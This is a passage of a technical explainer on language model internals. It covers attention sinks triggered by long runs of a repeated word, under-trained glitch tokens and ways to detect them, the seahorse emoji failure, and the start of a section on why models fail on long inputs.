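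These sequences contained only the repeated token. In ordinary use, a prompt comes first, usually preceded by a special token that marks the start of the text. The copies can then attend to those earlier tokens, and the model fails only after many more copies.

### How a run of one word imitates the start of a text

Yona and colleagues worked out the steps mainly in Llama-2-7B, which encodes position by rotating the queries and keys. The rotation affects how strongly two tokens attend to each other but doesn't label any token as the first, so the first layer has to identify that token indirectly.

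The model distinguishes the first token from later ones using attention heads that give a token a low score for itself and higher scores for other tokens. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so all its attention goes to itself. This makes its output differ from that of every later token, and a single neuron in the first MLP perfectly separates first tokens from later ones.

In the next layer, two of roughly 11,000 neurons respond to this difference and add very large values to the first token's hidden state. Yona and colleagues call them sink neurons. The enlarged hidden state then attracts attention in later layers, which makes the token a sink.

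When a prompt is followed by a thousand copies of one word, nearly all the tokens the last copy can attend to are copies of the same word, with the same value vector. Averaging these vectors gives almost the same result as if the last copy attended only to itself, as a first token does. The first layer therefore marks it as a first token, and the sink neurons enlarge its hidden state too.

The convergence theorem applies to a fixed prompt of $k$ tokens followed by $n$ copies of a token. As $n$ grows, the model's representation of the last copy approaches the representation the token would have if it were the entire text.

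The proof for one layer is short. Let $v$ be the value vector of the repeated token, $v_1, \dots, v_k$ the value vectors of the prompt tokens, and $\alpha_j$ the share of attention that the last copy gives to prompt token $j$. The head's output is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j v_j + \Big(1-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\Big)v$$

A token on its own would give $v$. The difference between the two is $\sum_j \alpha_j (v_j - v)$, so it depends only on how much attention the prompt still gets. Attention scores can't differ by more than some fixed amount $\delta$, which means that no prompt token's share can exceed $e^\delta/n$. If no value vector is longer than $r$, the difference is at most

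$$\frac{2rk\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

Doubling the number of copies halves this bound. The result extends to many layers because each layer can magnify a difference by only a limited factor.

A small calculation shows how the prompt fades. Suppose it has five tokens, each with a score of 3, and every copy has a score of 0, so the head strongly favours the prompt. The prompt's total share is $5e^3/(5e^3+n)$:

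| Copies of the word | Share of attention on the prompt |
|---|---|
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 4,000 | 2.4% |

Each prompt token counts for about 20 copies, but the copies eventually outnumber it anyway. Raising the prompt's score from 3 to 4.4 would quadruple the number of copies needed to reach a given share. Fairly small differences between models could thus produce large differences in how much repetition they tolerate. Yona and colleagues did find a wide range:

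| Model | Copies needed to create false sinks | Sink neurons found |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B | 450 | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,200 | 2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4,000 | 2 |

The theorem only describes what happens eventually, so it doesn't predict these numbers. But in Llama-2, the output of the first attention layer came visibly close to its limit within 500 copies.

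Federico Barbero, who also worked on this paper, had earlier proved a related result, known as representational collapse, with other colleagues. If long runs of a token all converge to the same representation, they become hard to tell apart. In the example above, going from 1,000 copies to 1,001 changes the prompt's share from 9.126% to 9.118%. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so such a small change may disappear in rounding. When that happens, the model's representation no longer shows how many copies it has written. This may be one reason models do so badly when asked to produce exactly 512 copies of a token, even when they never drift into other text.

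### Testing the sink neurons

Yona and colleagues tested the role of the sink neurons by setting the neurons' activations to zero in all four models. The hidden states of both the first token and the repeated tokens became much smaller, which is good causal evidence that the same neurons enlarge both. The experiment measured the size of hidden states, not the text the models generated, so it doesn't show that these neurons make the model stop repeating the word.

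The patch comes closer to testing this. It records a sink neuron's normally low activation at the second token and imposes that value on all later tokens. The first token can still become a sink, but no other token can become one through that neuron. In the published examples from Llama-1, the unpatched model drifted away from the word, while the patched model kept repeating it. One unpatched output drifted into a short essay on nineteenth-century America, then got stuck repeating the same few sentences.

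The patch helps, which suggests that false sinks contribute to the failure at the lengths where models fail in practice. The convergence theorem suggests a simpler explanation. If the last copy looks like the start of a new text, the model has effectively lost the user's request, and we would expect it to write something unrelated even without false sinks. But losing the request this way would not depend on one particular neuron. The evidence from the patch is thin, since it comes from a handful of examples and Yona and colleagues don't report how often the patch works.

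The patch changed scores on five standard benchmarks only slightly, by between −1.8 and +1.0 percentage points. Yona and colleagues call the changes negligible, which seems right for Llama-2, where four of the five scores rose slightly. In Mistral, all five fell, by 0.5 to 1.1 points, so the patch may cause a small but real loss in performance there.

The theory also predicts the effect in some texts that don't repeat a word. In Llama-2, different first-layer heads handle different groups of tokens. If a text consists only of tokens from one group, the head for that group should have trouble detecting a token that counts as "other". Such texts did produce the same enlarged hidden states, so a filter that only looks for repeated words would miss them. These measurements concern hidden states, and nobody has established how often such texts disrupt a model's output.

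Several findings fit the explanation less well. Some words don't create sinks in Llama-2 even after more than a thousand copies, and the theorem doesn't explain why. The division of labour between first-layer heads appeared only in Llama-2, so the other models must identify the first token in some other way. Yona and colleagues also show that Pythia-12B stops repeating a word after only 50 copies, far fewer than any of the four main models needed. Pythia-12B could have an unusually low threshold, or models may be able to stop repeating a word without false sinks.

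They report that repeated tokens attract about as much attention as a normal first token does. With hundreds of copies, this can't be true of each one, since the attention shares sum to one. The measurements by Gu and colleagues suggest instead that the copies jointly take the attention that a single sink would normally receive. The weakest step in the explanation is the one from the false sinks to the unrelated text. A sink with a short value vector is harmless wherever it is, so it isn't obvious why many sinks should do more damage than one.

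### A milder effect of much shorter runs

Repeating a word can distort a model's predictions long before the model stops repeating it. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, gave language models up to 30 copies of a noun and measured the noun's probability at two points. The first was directly after the copies, where the probability rose and then levelled off in the three models tested, as self-reinforcement would predict. The second was in a new sentence after the copies, where the probability typically rose and then fell across the 13 models tested. In Qwen2.5-14B, the average probability in the new sentence peaked at 22% after three copies and fell to 6.5% after 30.

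All 13 models showed some decline, although the smallest averaged only 14%. The decline depended on exact repetition. The noun was much less probable after blocks of random words, related words or another repeated word than after 30 copies of itself.

The attention patterns partly resemble a spread-out sink. In the models that generate text from left to right, each copy received less attention as the number of copies grew, but the block as a whole received more. A spread-out sink can't fully explain the decline in predictions, because the predictions of ModernBERT, which fills in gaps using text on both sides, declined too even though the block's total attention did not grow. Wang does not attribute the decline to sinks. Thirty copies are also far fewer than the 450 that Llama-1 needed, so some odd effects of repeated words may not involve false sinks.

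### What makes the first token special

Several studies from 2026 examined how sinks form. They support the central claim about repeated words more strongly than the original experiments did, but they show that the claim can't apply to every model.

*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) tested three things that set the first token apart: the special start token, the position encoding and the fact that it can attend only to itself. Moving the start token to position 16 created a sink there, but in most models the new first token was also a strong sink. Changing the position encoding of the first token's key made little difference.

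They then took an ordinary token at position 16 and forced it to attend only to itself. The token became a sink in all five models they tested. The share of heads with a sink at that position rose from 1% to 84% in Llama-2-7B and from 0% to 51% in Qwen2-7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral. Intervening in only the first three layers produced at least 90% of the effect, which is consistent with the early-layer mechanism that Yona and colleagues found.

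Li and colleagues obtained the same result in Llama-2 and Llama-3 by blocking a token's view of everything before it. Their interpretation is statistical. If the value vectors at different positions vary independently with variance $\sigma^2$, a weighted average of them has variance

$$\sigma^2\sum_j a_j^2$$

The first token puts all its attention on itself, so the variance of its attention output stays at $\sigma^2$. A token that spreads its attention evenly over ten positions has a tenth of that variance. But if all ten tokens are identical, their average varies as much as a single value vector, so repeated tokens keep the high variance that normally distinguishes the first token.

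Li and colleagues argue this last point but don't test it on repeated tokens. Kiya and colleagues tested it by giving models 64 copies of a random token, with no start token or prompt. In Llama-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2, the hidden states became very large at every position, even though attention was spread across the copies. When the second or third token was different, the effect largely disappeared from the positions after it. In Mistral and Pythia-1B, the effects were weaker and depended more on the choice of tokens.

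This is the clearest evidence that the model processes repeated tokens like a first token, since it doesn't require changing anything inside the model. It also shows how a prompt prevents this, because a single different token restored normal hidden states in a short run. But Kiya and colleagues looked only at hidden states and attention, so their results don't show whether the models would have stopped repeating.

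Kiya and colleagues explain the intervention slightly differently from Li and colleagues, emphasising that the output contains a single unmixed value vector rather than the output's high variance. An experiment by Li and colleagues favours the variance explanation. They left a token's attention unchanged but pushed its attention output further from the average output, and the token became a sink. Simply making the output larger did not have this effect. An unmixed value vector may therefore matter mainly because it keeps the output far from the average.

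### From an unusual output to a massive activation

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how one or two early MLPs can turn a modest difference into a huge one. For a few entries of the hidden state, an MLP's output is approximately

$$\lambda\,(s\cdot h)^2$$

Here $h$ is the token's normalised hidden state, $s$ is a direction that triggers the MLP, and $\lambda$ is a very large number. Because of the square, a token ten times better aligned with $s$ gets a hundred times as much output. The first token's attention output is always the same linear function of its own hidden state, and training has shaped that function so that its output points towards $s$. When Sun and colleagues put every vocabulary entry in first position, at least 98% of them developed massive activations in each of seven models. Most of the exceptions were rare characters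 that training had barely changed.

The next attention layer normalises the hidden state, which removes its size but leaves a vector dominated by a few entries. This vector is nearly the same for every sink token, so heads can easily learn queries that match it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, likewise found that massive activations appear within a single layer and attention sinks in the layer after it. Li and colleagues identified neuron 7890 in Llama-2, the same one Yona and colleagues had found.

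The studies therefore agree fairly well on Llama-like models. The first token is unusual because it can't average over other tokens. Early MLPs amplify this difference, and later heads respond to the result.

The last link is a habit of these models, however, and not a necessity. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with one change at a time:

| Version | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
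|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| Fixed gate on each head | 41.3% | 1,884 | 10.1 |
| Input-dependent gate on each head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |

Extra normalisation made the activations much smaller but left the sinks almost unchanged. Training only on positions with a lot of earlier text greatly reduced the sinks but made the activations ten times larger. Sun and colleagues conclude from the second result that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby text is enough.

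*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes an explanation for why attention sinks and massive activations usually occur together. During training, a token that attracts a lot of attention also receives a large share of the gradients, the signals that adjust the model's weights. The paper proposes that the model learns massive activations to absorb these gradients, and reports that a modified training method suppressed the activations but kept the sinks. On this view, sinks cause massive activations to develop during training, even though the activations come first when a trained model processes a text.

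### Models that mark the first token differently

GPT-2 forms its attention sink differently. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink to the learned vector for position one. The first MLP amplifies this vector, and a constant term in later queries matches the result. On average, the heads studied gave the first token 56% of their attention. Replacing that token's position vector with the one for position two reduced this to 2%, while erasing the token's own embedding made no difference.

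This explains why the repeated-token test by Gu and colleagues barely affected GPT2-XL, where 62% of heads kept their sink. Repeating a token can't reproduce a vector that the model adds only at position one. The convergence theorem assumes that position affects only the queries and keys, so it doesn't cover GPT-2. If false sinks cause models to abandon repeated words, GPT-2 should be less prone to this failure than Llama.

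Unlike left-to-right models, diffusion language models start from masked tokens and fill them in over several rounds, so the first token can normally attend to the rest of the text. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that these models also have sinks, but that the sinks move around and often fall on masks or spaces. This fits the idea that the left-to-right restriction makes the first position special. It also suggests that softmax models send surplus attention to sinks even without that restriction.

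### Would a model without sinks keep repeating?

The most direct test would be to ask models without ordinary sinks to repeat a word. Such models now exist. Some, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, have gates that let a head reduce its own output, so that it no longer needs a sink in order to do nothing. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, only gates that responded to the current input had this effect, and a gate with a fixed setting left the sinks in place. OpenAI's gpt-oss models instead add a learned term to the denominator of the softmax:

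$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the attention score and $b$ is a number that each head learns. The shares of the real tokens can now sum to less than one, because the extra term takes up the rest.

A gate doesn't prevent the convergence, because the last copy in a long run and a lone token would have nearly the same hidden state and therefore nearly the same gate setting. The first layer would still produce nearly the same output for both, but later layers would have little or no mechanism for turning that output into a sink. A gated model should therefore keep repeating the word for much longer than a standard model if false sinks cause the failure, but fail after roughly as many copies if losing the prompt is enough.

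With the learned term, the first layer could in principle avoid the confusion. Suppose that $b$ and all the scores are zero. A token on its own passes on half of its value vector, because the extra term takes half of the attention weight. The last of 1,000 copies passes on 99.9% of it. A long run would no longer look like a first token, although 1,000 copies would still be hard for the model to distinguish from 1,001.

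Nobody seems to have published such a test. Comparing Qwen3-Next with Llama would not be conclusive, because the models differ in many other ways and their developers may have trained them to handle requests for endless repetition. The models that Sun and colleagues trained would be much better suited, because each differs from the standard version in one respect. The version with extra normalisation would be especially useful because it has normal sinks but small activations. Testing it could show whether the failure to repeat a word comes from the enlarged hidden states or from the attention they attract.

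A version of the test on GPT-2 would take less compute. The model's 1,024-token limit fits more than twice the 450 copies that produced false sinks in Llama-1. If GPT-2 also stopped repeating the word within that limit, at least some of these failures would need a different explanation.

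## Glitch tokens and vocabulary the model never learned

Glitch tokens are vocabulary entries that a model has trouble repeating even once. When a user asks the model to repeat one, it may output a different word, a claim that it didn't hear, or an insult. Developers usually set a model's vocabulary before they train the model, and often use different text for the two steps. A token can be common in the text used to build the vocabulary but nearly absent from the training text, so the model hardly learns to process or produce it.

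### An accidental discovery

In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe coming across glitch tokens while studying whether GPT models' embeddings place tokens with related meanings close together. They had sorted the embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each one. The same few strings kept turning up whatever the cluster was about, including " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". A web search explained little, so they asked ChatGPT about the strings and got bewildering responses.

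They then asked an older GPT-3 model, davinci-instruct-beta, to repeat each string at temperature zero. The responses varied widely:

| Kind of response | String to repeat | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Another word | " guiIcon" | "idiosyncrasy" |
| Evasion | Many of the strings | "I can't hear you." |
| Insult | "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |
| Spelling out a non-word | "oreAndOnline" | "N-E-S-T-A-R-D" |
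| Another glitch token | "EStreamFrame" | "The string is 'SpaceEngineers'." |

Some prompts gave different outputs on different runs, which shouldn't happen at temperature zero. "StreamerBot" produced an insult on some runs and an evasion on others. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several continuations had almost equal logits, so tiny rounding errors determined which was highest.

To find more of these tokens, they asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat every entry in the vocabulary, then gave the few thousand it failed on to ChatGPT in lists of 50. ChatGPT also failed to repeat 374 of them. They described 241 of these as "merely confused", such as "ignty", which ChatGPT repeated as "sovereignty". "ignty" appears often in training data, but almost always inside that word. The other 133 were truly weird. By 14 February 2023, ChatGPT no longer showed the behaviour, though davinci-instruct-beta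 still did.

### From a counting forum to the vocabulary

Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new entry until the vocabulary is full. A long string can therefore get its own entry just because it appears often in the text used to build the tokenizer.

In the comments on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, readers traced several of the strange tokens, including TheNitromeFan and SolidGoldMagikarp, to usernames on the leaderboard of r/counting. Members of this Reddit forum count upwards one post at a time. The token " davidjl" probably comes from the user davidjl123, who had made 163,477 posts there according to Willison (2023). If OpenAI's developers used Reddit threads to build the tokenizer and later filtered number-only posts out of the training text, the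 usernames would have stayed in the vocabulary but almost never appeared in training. This is an inference, because the training text isn't public.

Byte-pair encoding also leaves unused fragments behind. It created " TheNitrome" as entry 42,089 and then merged it with "Fan" to make entry 42,090. The tokenizer then encoded the full username as the longer token, so the shorter one was almost never used.

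Glitch tokens are easier to trace to their source in StarCoder2, an open model for computer code, because its developers published the text they used for the tokenizer. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several of its long glitch tokens to one document, which illustrated the maximum length of variable names by repeating dummy Latin text without spaces. Another file, a list of solutions to a Wordle game sorted by dialect, accounts for several tokens related to Swiss German.

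The best evidence that the mismatch matters comes from models that share a tokenizer but not their training text. Land and Bartolo picked out the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary and counted how many of those tokens the model could hardly be made to produce:

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed / tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 | 49 / 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2, with other training text | 200 / 999 |
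| Phi-2 | GPT-2, with other training text | 103 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Built from the model's own training text | 10 / 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX, with other training text | 178 / 993 |
| Gemma 2B | Gemma | 3,161 / 5,117 |
| Gemma 7B | Gemma | 800 / 5,117 |

Two models that use the GPT-NeoX vocabulary had 10 and 178 glitch tokens. " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test in GPT-J and Phi-2 but was not among the confirmed tokens in GPT-2, the model the vocabulary was made for. The models also differ in size and training method. Such differences can matter a lot, since the two Gemma models share a vocabulary but one has four times as many glitch tokens as the other.

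### What training does to an unused entry

A token has two vectors. Its embedding represents it in the input, and its output vector $u_i$ determines its logit, $z_i = u_i \cdot h$, where $h$ is the last hidden state. If the token never appears in the training data, training affects these two vectors very differently.

At every position, training lowers the loss $-\log p_c$, where $c$ is the correct next token. The slope of this loss with respect to an output vector is

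$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = (p_i - y_i)\,h$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. A token that is never correct always has $y_i = 0$, so each update subtracts a small multiple of $h$ from its output vector. Over many updates, all the unused tokens move in roughly the same direction, away from the average hidden state, until their logits are very low. In this sense the model does learn something about an unused token, namely that it should never be the next one.

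The embedding gets no such updates, because a token that isn't in the input can't affect the loss through its embedding. The only thing that may change it is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights slightly at every step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step multiplies the embedding by 0.99997. After 100,000 steps about 5% of its length is left:

$$0.99997^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-3} \approx 0.05$$

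Without weight decay, an unused token's embedding keeps its random starting value. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, and looking for short embeddings did not reveal its unused tokens. Version 1.7 applied weight decay to the embeddings, and those of its unused tokens are close to zero. In either case, the vector contains no information about the token's string, and training has adjusted the later layers to work with other vectors.

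Some models, including GPT-2, use the same vector to represent a token as input and to score it as output. Updates that make an unused token unlikely as output therefore also move its input embedding. A reader of Rumbelow and Watkins's original post argued that this explains much of what they saw in GPT-2's embeddings and that the pattern might not carry over to GPT-3.

The position of these embeddings varies between models. In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) measured each token's distance from the average of all embeddings. In GPT-J, which has separate input and output vectors, many glitch tokens had a distance of about 0.06, compared with 1.00 for a typical token. In the smallest GPT-2, many were also unusually close, at about 1.5 compared with 3.4. But in GPT-2 XL, glitch tokens were among the farthest from the average, at about 3.3 compared with 1.8. Both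 GPT-2 models use the same vectors for input and output, so sharing alone can't explain the difference. Closeness to the average first drew attention to these tokens, but it evidently isn't what makes them fail.

They also gave each model three examples of a string being repeated, followed by a string to repeat:

| Model | Glitch tokens | English words | Nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
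| GPT-2 XL | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The models could copy nonsense strings, which they had presumably never seen either, because the tokenizer splits them into short pieces that are common in training. An unfamiliar string is therefore easy to copy as long as its tokens are familiar.

To copy a token, an induction head has to read the token's identity from its embedding and then raise its logit through its output vector. Both steps are a problem for an unused token. In Jamba, a hybrid of a transformer and the Mamba architecture, only the second step is a problem for the start-of-text marker, which appeared often in training but only as input. Land and Bartolo's measurements show that the marker's embedding is well trained, but the model gave the marker a probability of at most about one in a hundred million even when prompted to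 repeat it.

### Scanning a vocabulary for glitch tokens

Land and Bartolo turned these effects of training into a test. For models with separate vectors, they rank tokens by the length of the embedding, and the shortest are the most suspicious. For models with shared vectors, they start from entries that are almost certainly unused, such as placeholders that developers reserve for later, and average their output vectors to get a reference $u_{\text{ref}}$. Each token's indicator is its cosine distance from that reference:

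$$C_i = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

A value near zero means that the token's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vectors of the unused entries. They then check the top 2% of candidates with repetitive prompts that make a normal token very likely to come next. If the candidate's probability stays below 1% on every prompt, they count it as confirmed.

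OLMo's developers supplied counts of how often each token appeared in training, so Land and Bartolo could check the indicators directly. The indicators tracked those counts over ten orders of magnitude, so they predict how common a token was, not only whether it was missing. When Land and Bartolo ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens, 191 failed, and more than 90% of those were in the top 2% of the indicator's ranking. The ranking requires only a pass over the model's weights. Most of the compute goes to the prompts, and testing only the top 2% of tokens avoids 98% of them.

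The indicator requires access to the weights, but many commercial models share a tokenizer with an open one. Land and Bartolo took strings that failed in open models and asked OpenAI's models to repeat them. All the models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of the strings. Some then could not distinguish the original string from their own incorrect copy, and some fell into repetition. GPT-4o has a new tokenizer and new glitch tokens, several of them apparently from Chinese advertisements. Some candidate strings acted as glitch tokens in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which seem to use a different tokenizer.

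Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) used different criteria in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*. They asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it and give its length, and counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. They found 7,895 glitch tokens among 182,517 entries in three vocabularies. The most common symptoms were spelling mistakes and random characters.

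GlitchHunter is a detection method based on the finding that glitch tokens tended to lie close together in embedding space. It links neighbouring embeddings into a graph, divides the graph into clusters, tests the clusters and repeats the process on the suspicious ones. Its reported precision was up to 99.44%, meaning that nearly all the tokens it flagged were glitch tokens by the study's definition. On average it found 63.2% of all such tokens, with 73% fewer queries and 80% less time than testing the whole vocabulary.

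*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) recorded attention shares and MLP activations while Llama 2 processed a request to repeat a token. The activations clustered together for normal tokens but were scattered for glitch tokens. The difference was largest in layers 19 to 31 of 32, which suggests that later layers amplify the disturbance. The GlitchProber method labels a small sample of tokens by testing them, compresses their activations to a few dimensions and trains a classifier to sort the rest. It reached an average F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness, with a maximum of 1) of 0.86 across five models and took about 40% less time than earlier methods.

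Zhang and colleagues also moved the MLP activations for glitch tokens towards the range found for normal tokens, and the models then handled about half of the glitch tokens correctly. There is little other causal evidence about what happens after the embedding. The result indicates that the unusual activations contribute to the failure and that, for many of these tokens, the model still has enough information to identify the string.

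GlitchMiner, by Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), searches for tokens that leave the model uncertain. It asks the model to repeat a token and measures the entropy of the prediction at the point where the token should appear. Testing every token this way would be slow, so it starts from one token $t_0$ with embedding $e_{t_0}$ and estimates the entropy of its 32 nearest neighbours from the slope:

$$\hat H(t) = H(t_0) + \nabla H(t_0)\cdot(e_t - e_{t_0})$$

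It tests the eight neighbours with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest actual entropy, and continues from there. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it with three different prompts. Wu and colleagues compared the methods by the number of such tokens among the first 1,000 candidates each one proposed:

| Model | GlitchHunter | Land and Bartolo | GlitchMiner |
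|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 61 | 100 | 319 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25 | 664 | 568 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 6 | 110 | 219 |
| Average of ten models | 41 | 554 | 612 |

GlitchMiner outperforms the simple indicator by about 10% on average, and most of that advantage comes from a few models. GlitchMiner also has to run the model and compute gradients throughout the search, whereas the indicator ranks the whole vocabulary without running the model.

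Testing for high entropy may also miss some of the most famous glitch tokens. ChatGPT reliably turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute" over many attempts, which suggests a confident prediction and therefore low entropy. On average, though, glitch tokens had higher entropy than normal tokens in all ten models, whereas entropy falls in a repetition loop.

Only about 4% of GlitchHunter's candidates were confirmed as glitch tokens here, although its developers, Li and colleagues, had reported a precision of 99%. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues counted a token as a glitch token if it failed a single test, and an ordinary token may well fail a question about its length because models receive tokens rather than letters.

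The same problem affects every count of glitch tokens. For 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Land and Bartolo confirmed 20, and GlitchMiner found 532 among its first 2,000 candidates. Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425, a fifth of the vocabulary, but they used a single prompt and required an exact match. Their test was so loose that many of the tokens are probably closer to "ignty" than to " SolidGoldMagikarp", which may also help explain why half of them could be repaired.

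### Why one token brings an insult and another an apology

Under-training predicts very well which tokens a model will fail to repeat, but it barely helps predict what the model will write instead. Nobody seems to have investigated this by tracing a glitch token through a model one attention head at a time.

Evasion perhaps has the simplest explanation. When one reader asked ChatGPT what "龍喚士" was, it replied that the question lacked information. The reader then told it to repeat the question, and it wrote "What is?", so the token had apparently had the same effect as a blank. If so, "I can't hear you" is a fairly sensible response to a request with a missing word, and the only fault is in how the model processed the token.

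Some substitutions may come from the little training a token received. ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". Another reader pointed out that usernames from r/counting would nearly always appear next to numbers, so a few leftover examples could have taught the model to treat them as numbers. This explanation is plausible for "182" but doesn't account for "distribute".

A model's response to a glitch token may also be due to chance. An untrained embedding is close to a random vector, which may happen to resemble the vector of a real word or push the later layers towards a certain kind of text. The response would then be arbitrary but stable for any one model. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* supports the claim of stability. It reports that a GPT-3 base model and the instruction-tuned models made from it gave correlated responses to glitch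 tokens, so the responses worked as a fingerprint of the original training.

Fine-tuning can still change which response a model gives. According to *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), the base model code-davinci-002 often responded to " SolidGoldMagikarp" with either "distribute" or "disperse". The related instruction-tuned model text-davinci-002 reliably chose "disperse", while text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT chose "distribute". Fine-tuning seems to have made the models favor one of a small set of responses that were already likely in the base model.

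Neither account deals with " newcom". This fragment of "newcomer" is a normal token, yet Rumbelow and Watkins estimate that it appeared in about 15% of the many thousands of responses they collected from davinci-instruct-beta. GPT-2 and GPT-J never showed this pattern. The insults are less well established than the substitutions. A reader who tried to reproduce the findings got the substitutions but no insults, but the reader seems to have used ChatGPT, whereas the original insults came from davinci-instruct-beta.

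Another reader suggested using access to the weights to move a token's embedding in small steps and record what the model writes at each point. The insults should disappear after a short move if they came from the exact random vector, but persist over a wide region if they came from a general tendency to produce hostile text when the input is unreadable.

### The seahorse emoji

A glitch token is a vocabulary entry without a learned meaning, but a model can also represent a concept that has no entry in its vocabulary. In September 2025, users noticed that GPT-5 wrote that a seahorse emoji existed, produced a different emoji, corrected itself, and tried again, sometimes many times. Unicode, the standard that defines emojis, has no seahorse. Get Info's *Long time no sea* reports that a much older character set did have one, but that wouldn't help a model produce it today.

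Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) reproduces an explanation by Brian Huang. To output any token, a model has to build a final hidden state that resembles that token's output vector. For a seahorse emoji, it builds something like "seahorse" plus "emoji", and the output layer picks the closest entry that exists.

As a toy example, suppose the hidden state has a strength of 2 for "emoji", 1 for "sea" and 1 for "horse", and each output vector has a 1 for every feature it includes. A fish emoji, with "emoji" and "sea", gets a logit of 3, and so does a horse emoji. The written word "seahorse" gets 2. A seahorse emoji would get the highest logit, 4, but it isn't in the vocabulary, so the model outputs a fish or horse emoji.

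So far the model has made an ordinary mistake. The output becomes degenerate because the wrong emoji is now part of the input, where the model can read it. The model recognises a fish, writes that this is wrong, and builds the same hidden state again. It detects the error every time but has no token that would fix it, whereas OpenAI's older models, when given glitch tokens, often failed to detect that their output differed from the request.

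The main evidence for this account is a 2025 analysis by Theia Vogel. According to Spicker, Vogel used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the hidden states of intermediate layers to show which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. The results fit Huang's explanation that the combined meaning forms first and the output layer then replaces it with the nearest available token.

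This support is limited. The logit lens can display only tokens that exist, so researchers have to infer a seahorse emoji from a mixture of related tokens. The request also contains the words "seahorse" and "emoji", so we would expect to find both ideas in the hidden states whatever the model was about to do. A stronger test would add an output vector for the missing emoji, built in the same way as those of real animal emojis, and check whether it gets the highest logit.

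The missing token also can't be the whole explanation, since a model that correctly denied that a seahorse emoji exists would never try to produce one. Vogel, quoted in *llms and the seahorse emoji* (2025), suggests that models may have learned the false belief from the many people who hold it, or generalised from the other sea animals in Unicode.

heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* found that ChatGPT struggled with the question, while Gemini and Meta AI answered it correctly. Both also referred to the blog post about the phenomenon, so they may have looked the answer up rather than learned it in training.

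## Why models fail on long inputs

Language models can also fail when every token is familiar and the answer is in the text. In the contract example, the model misses the notice period even though the whole contract fits in its context window, the longest text it can process at once.

Researchers have proposed three main explanations. The first, called dilution, is that attention may spread over so many tokens that too little reaches the contract's notice period. The second is that other passages, such as the notice periods in two old drafts attached to the contract, may draw attention away from the correct one. The third is that the contract may be so long that the model has to connect tokens at positions or distances that were rare in its training.

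A longer document usually has more tokens, more passages that resemble each other, and greater distances between tokens, so an ordinary test of long inputs can't separate these causes, which have different remedies. Shortening the contract would help with dilution, removing the old drafts would help with competition, and training on longer texts would help with unfamiliar distances.

### How much attention reaches the evidence

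Call the passage with the answer the evidence, and for simplicity treat it as a single token. If a head gives it the score $s^*$ and gives the other tokens scores $s_j$, the evidence receives this share of the head's attention:

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose one token of evidence has an attention score of 12 and 32,000 neutral tokens each score 0. The evidence gets 0.84 of the attention. A rival token that also scores 12 takes as much attention as about 163,000 neutral tokens, so adding one cuts the evidence's share to 0.46, and adding three cuts it to 0.24.

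Neutral tokens do little harm here only because the evidence scores so high. With a score of 8, the evidence still dominates a short text but nearly disappears in a long one:

| Score of the evidence | 500 neutral tokens | 32,000 neutral tokens | 1,000,000 neutral tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.997 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.003 |

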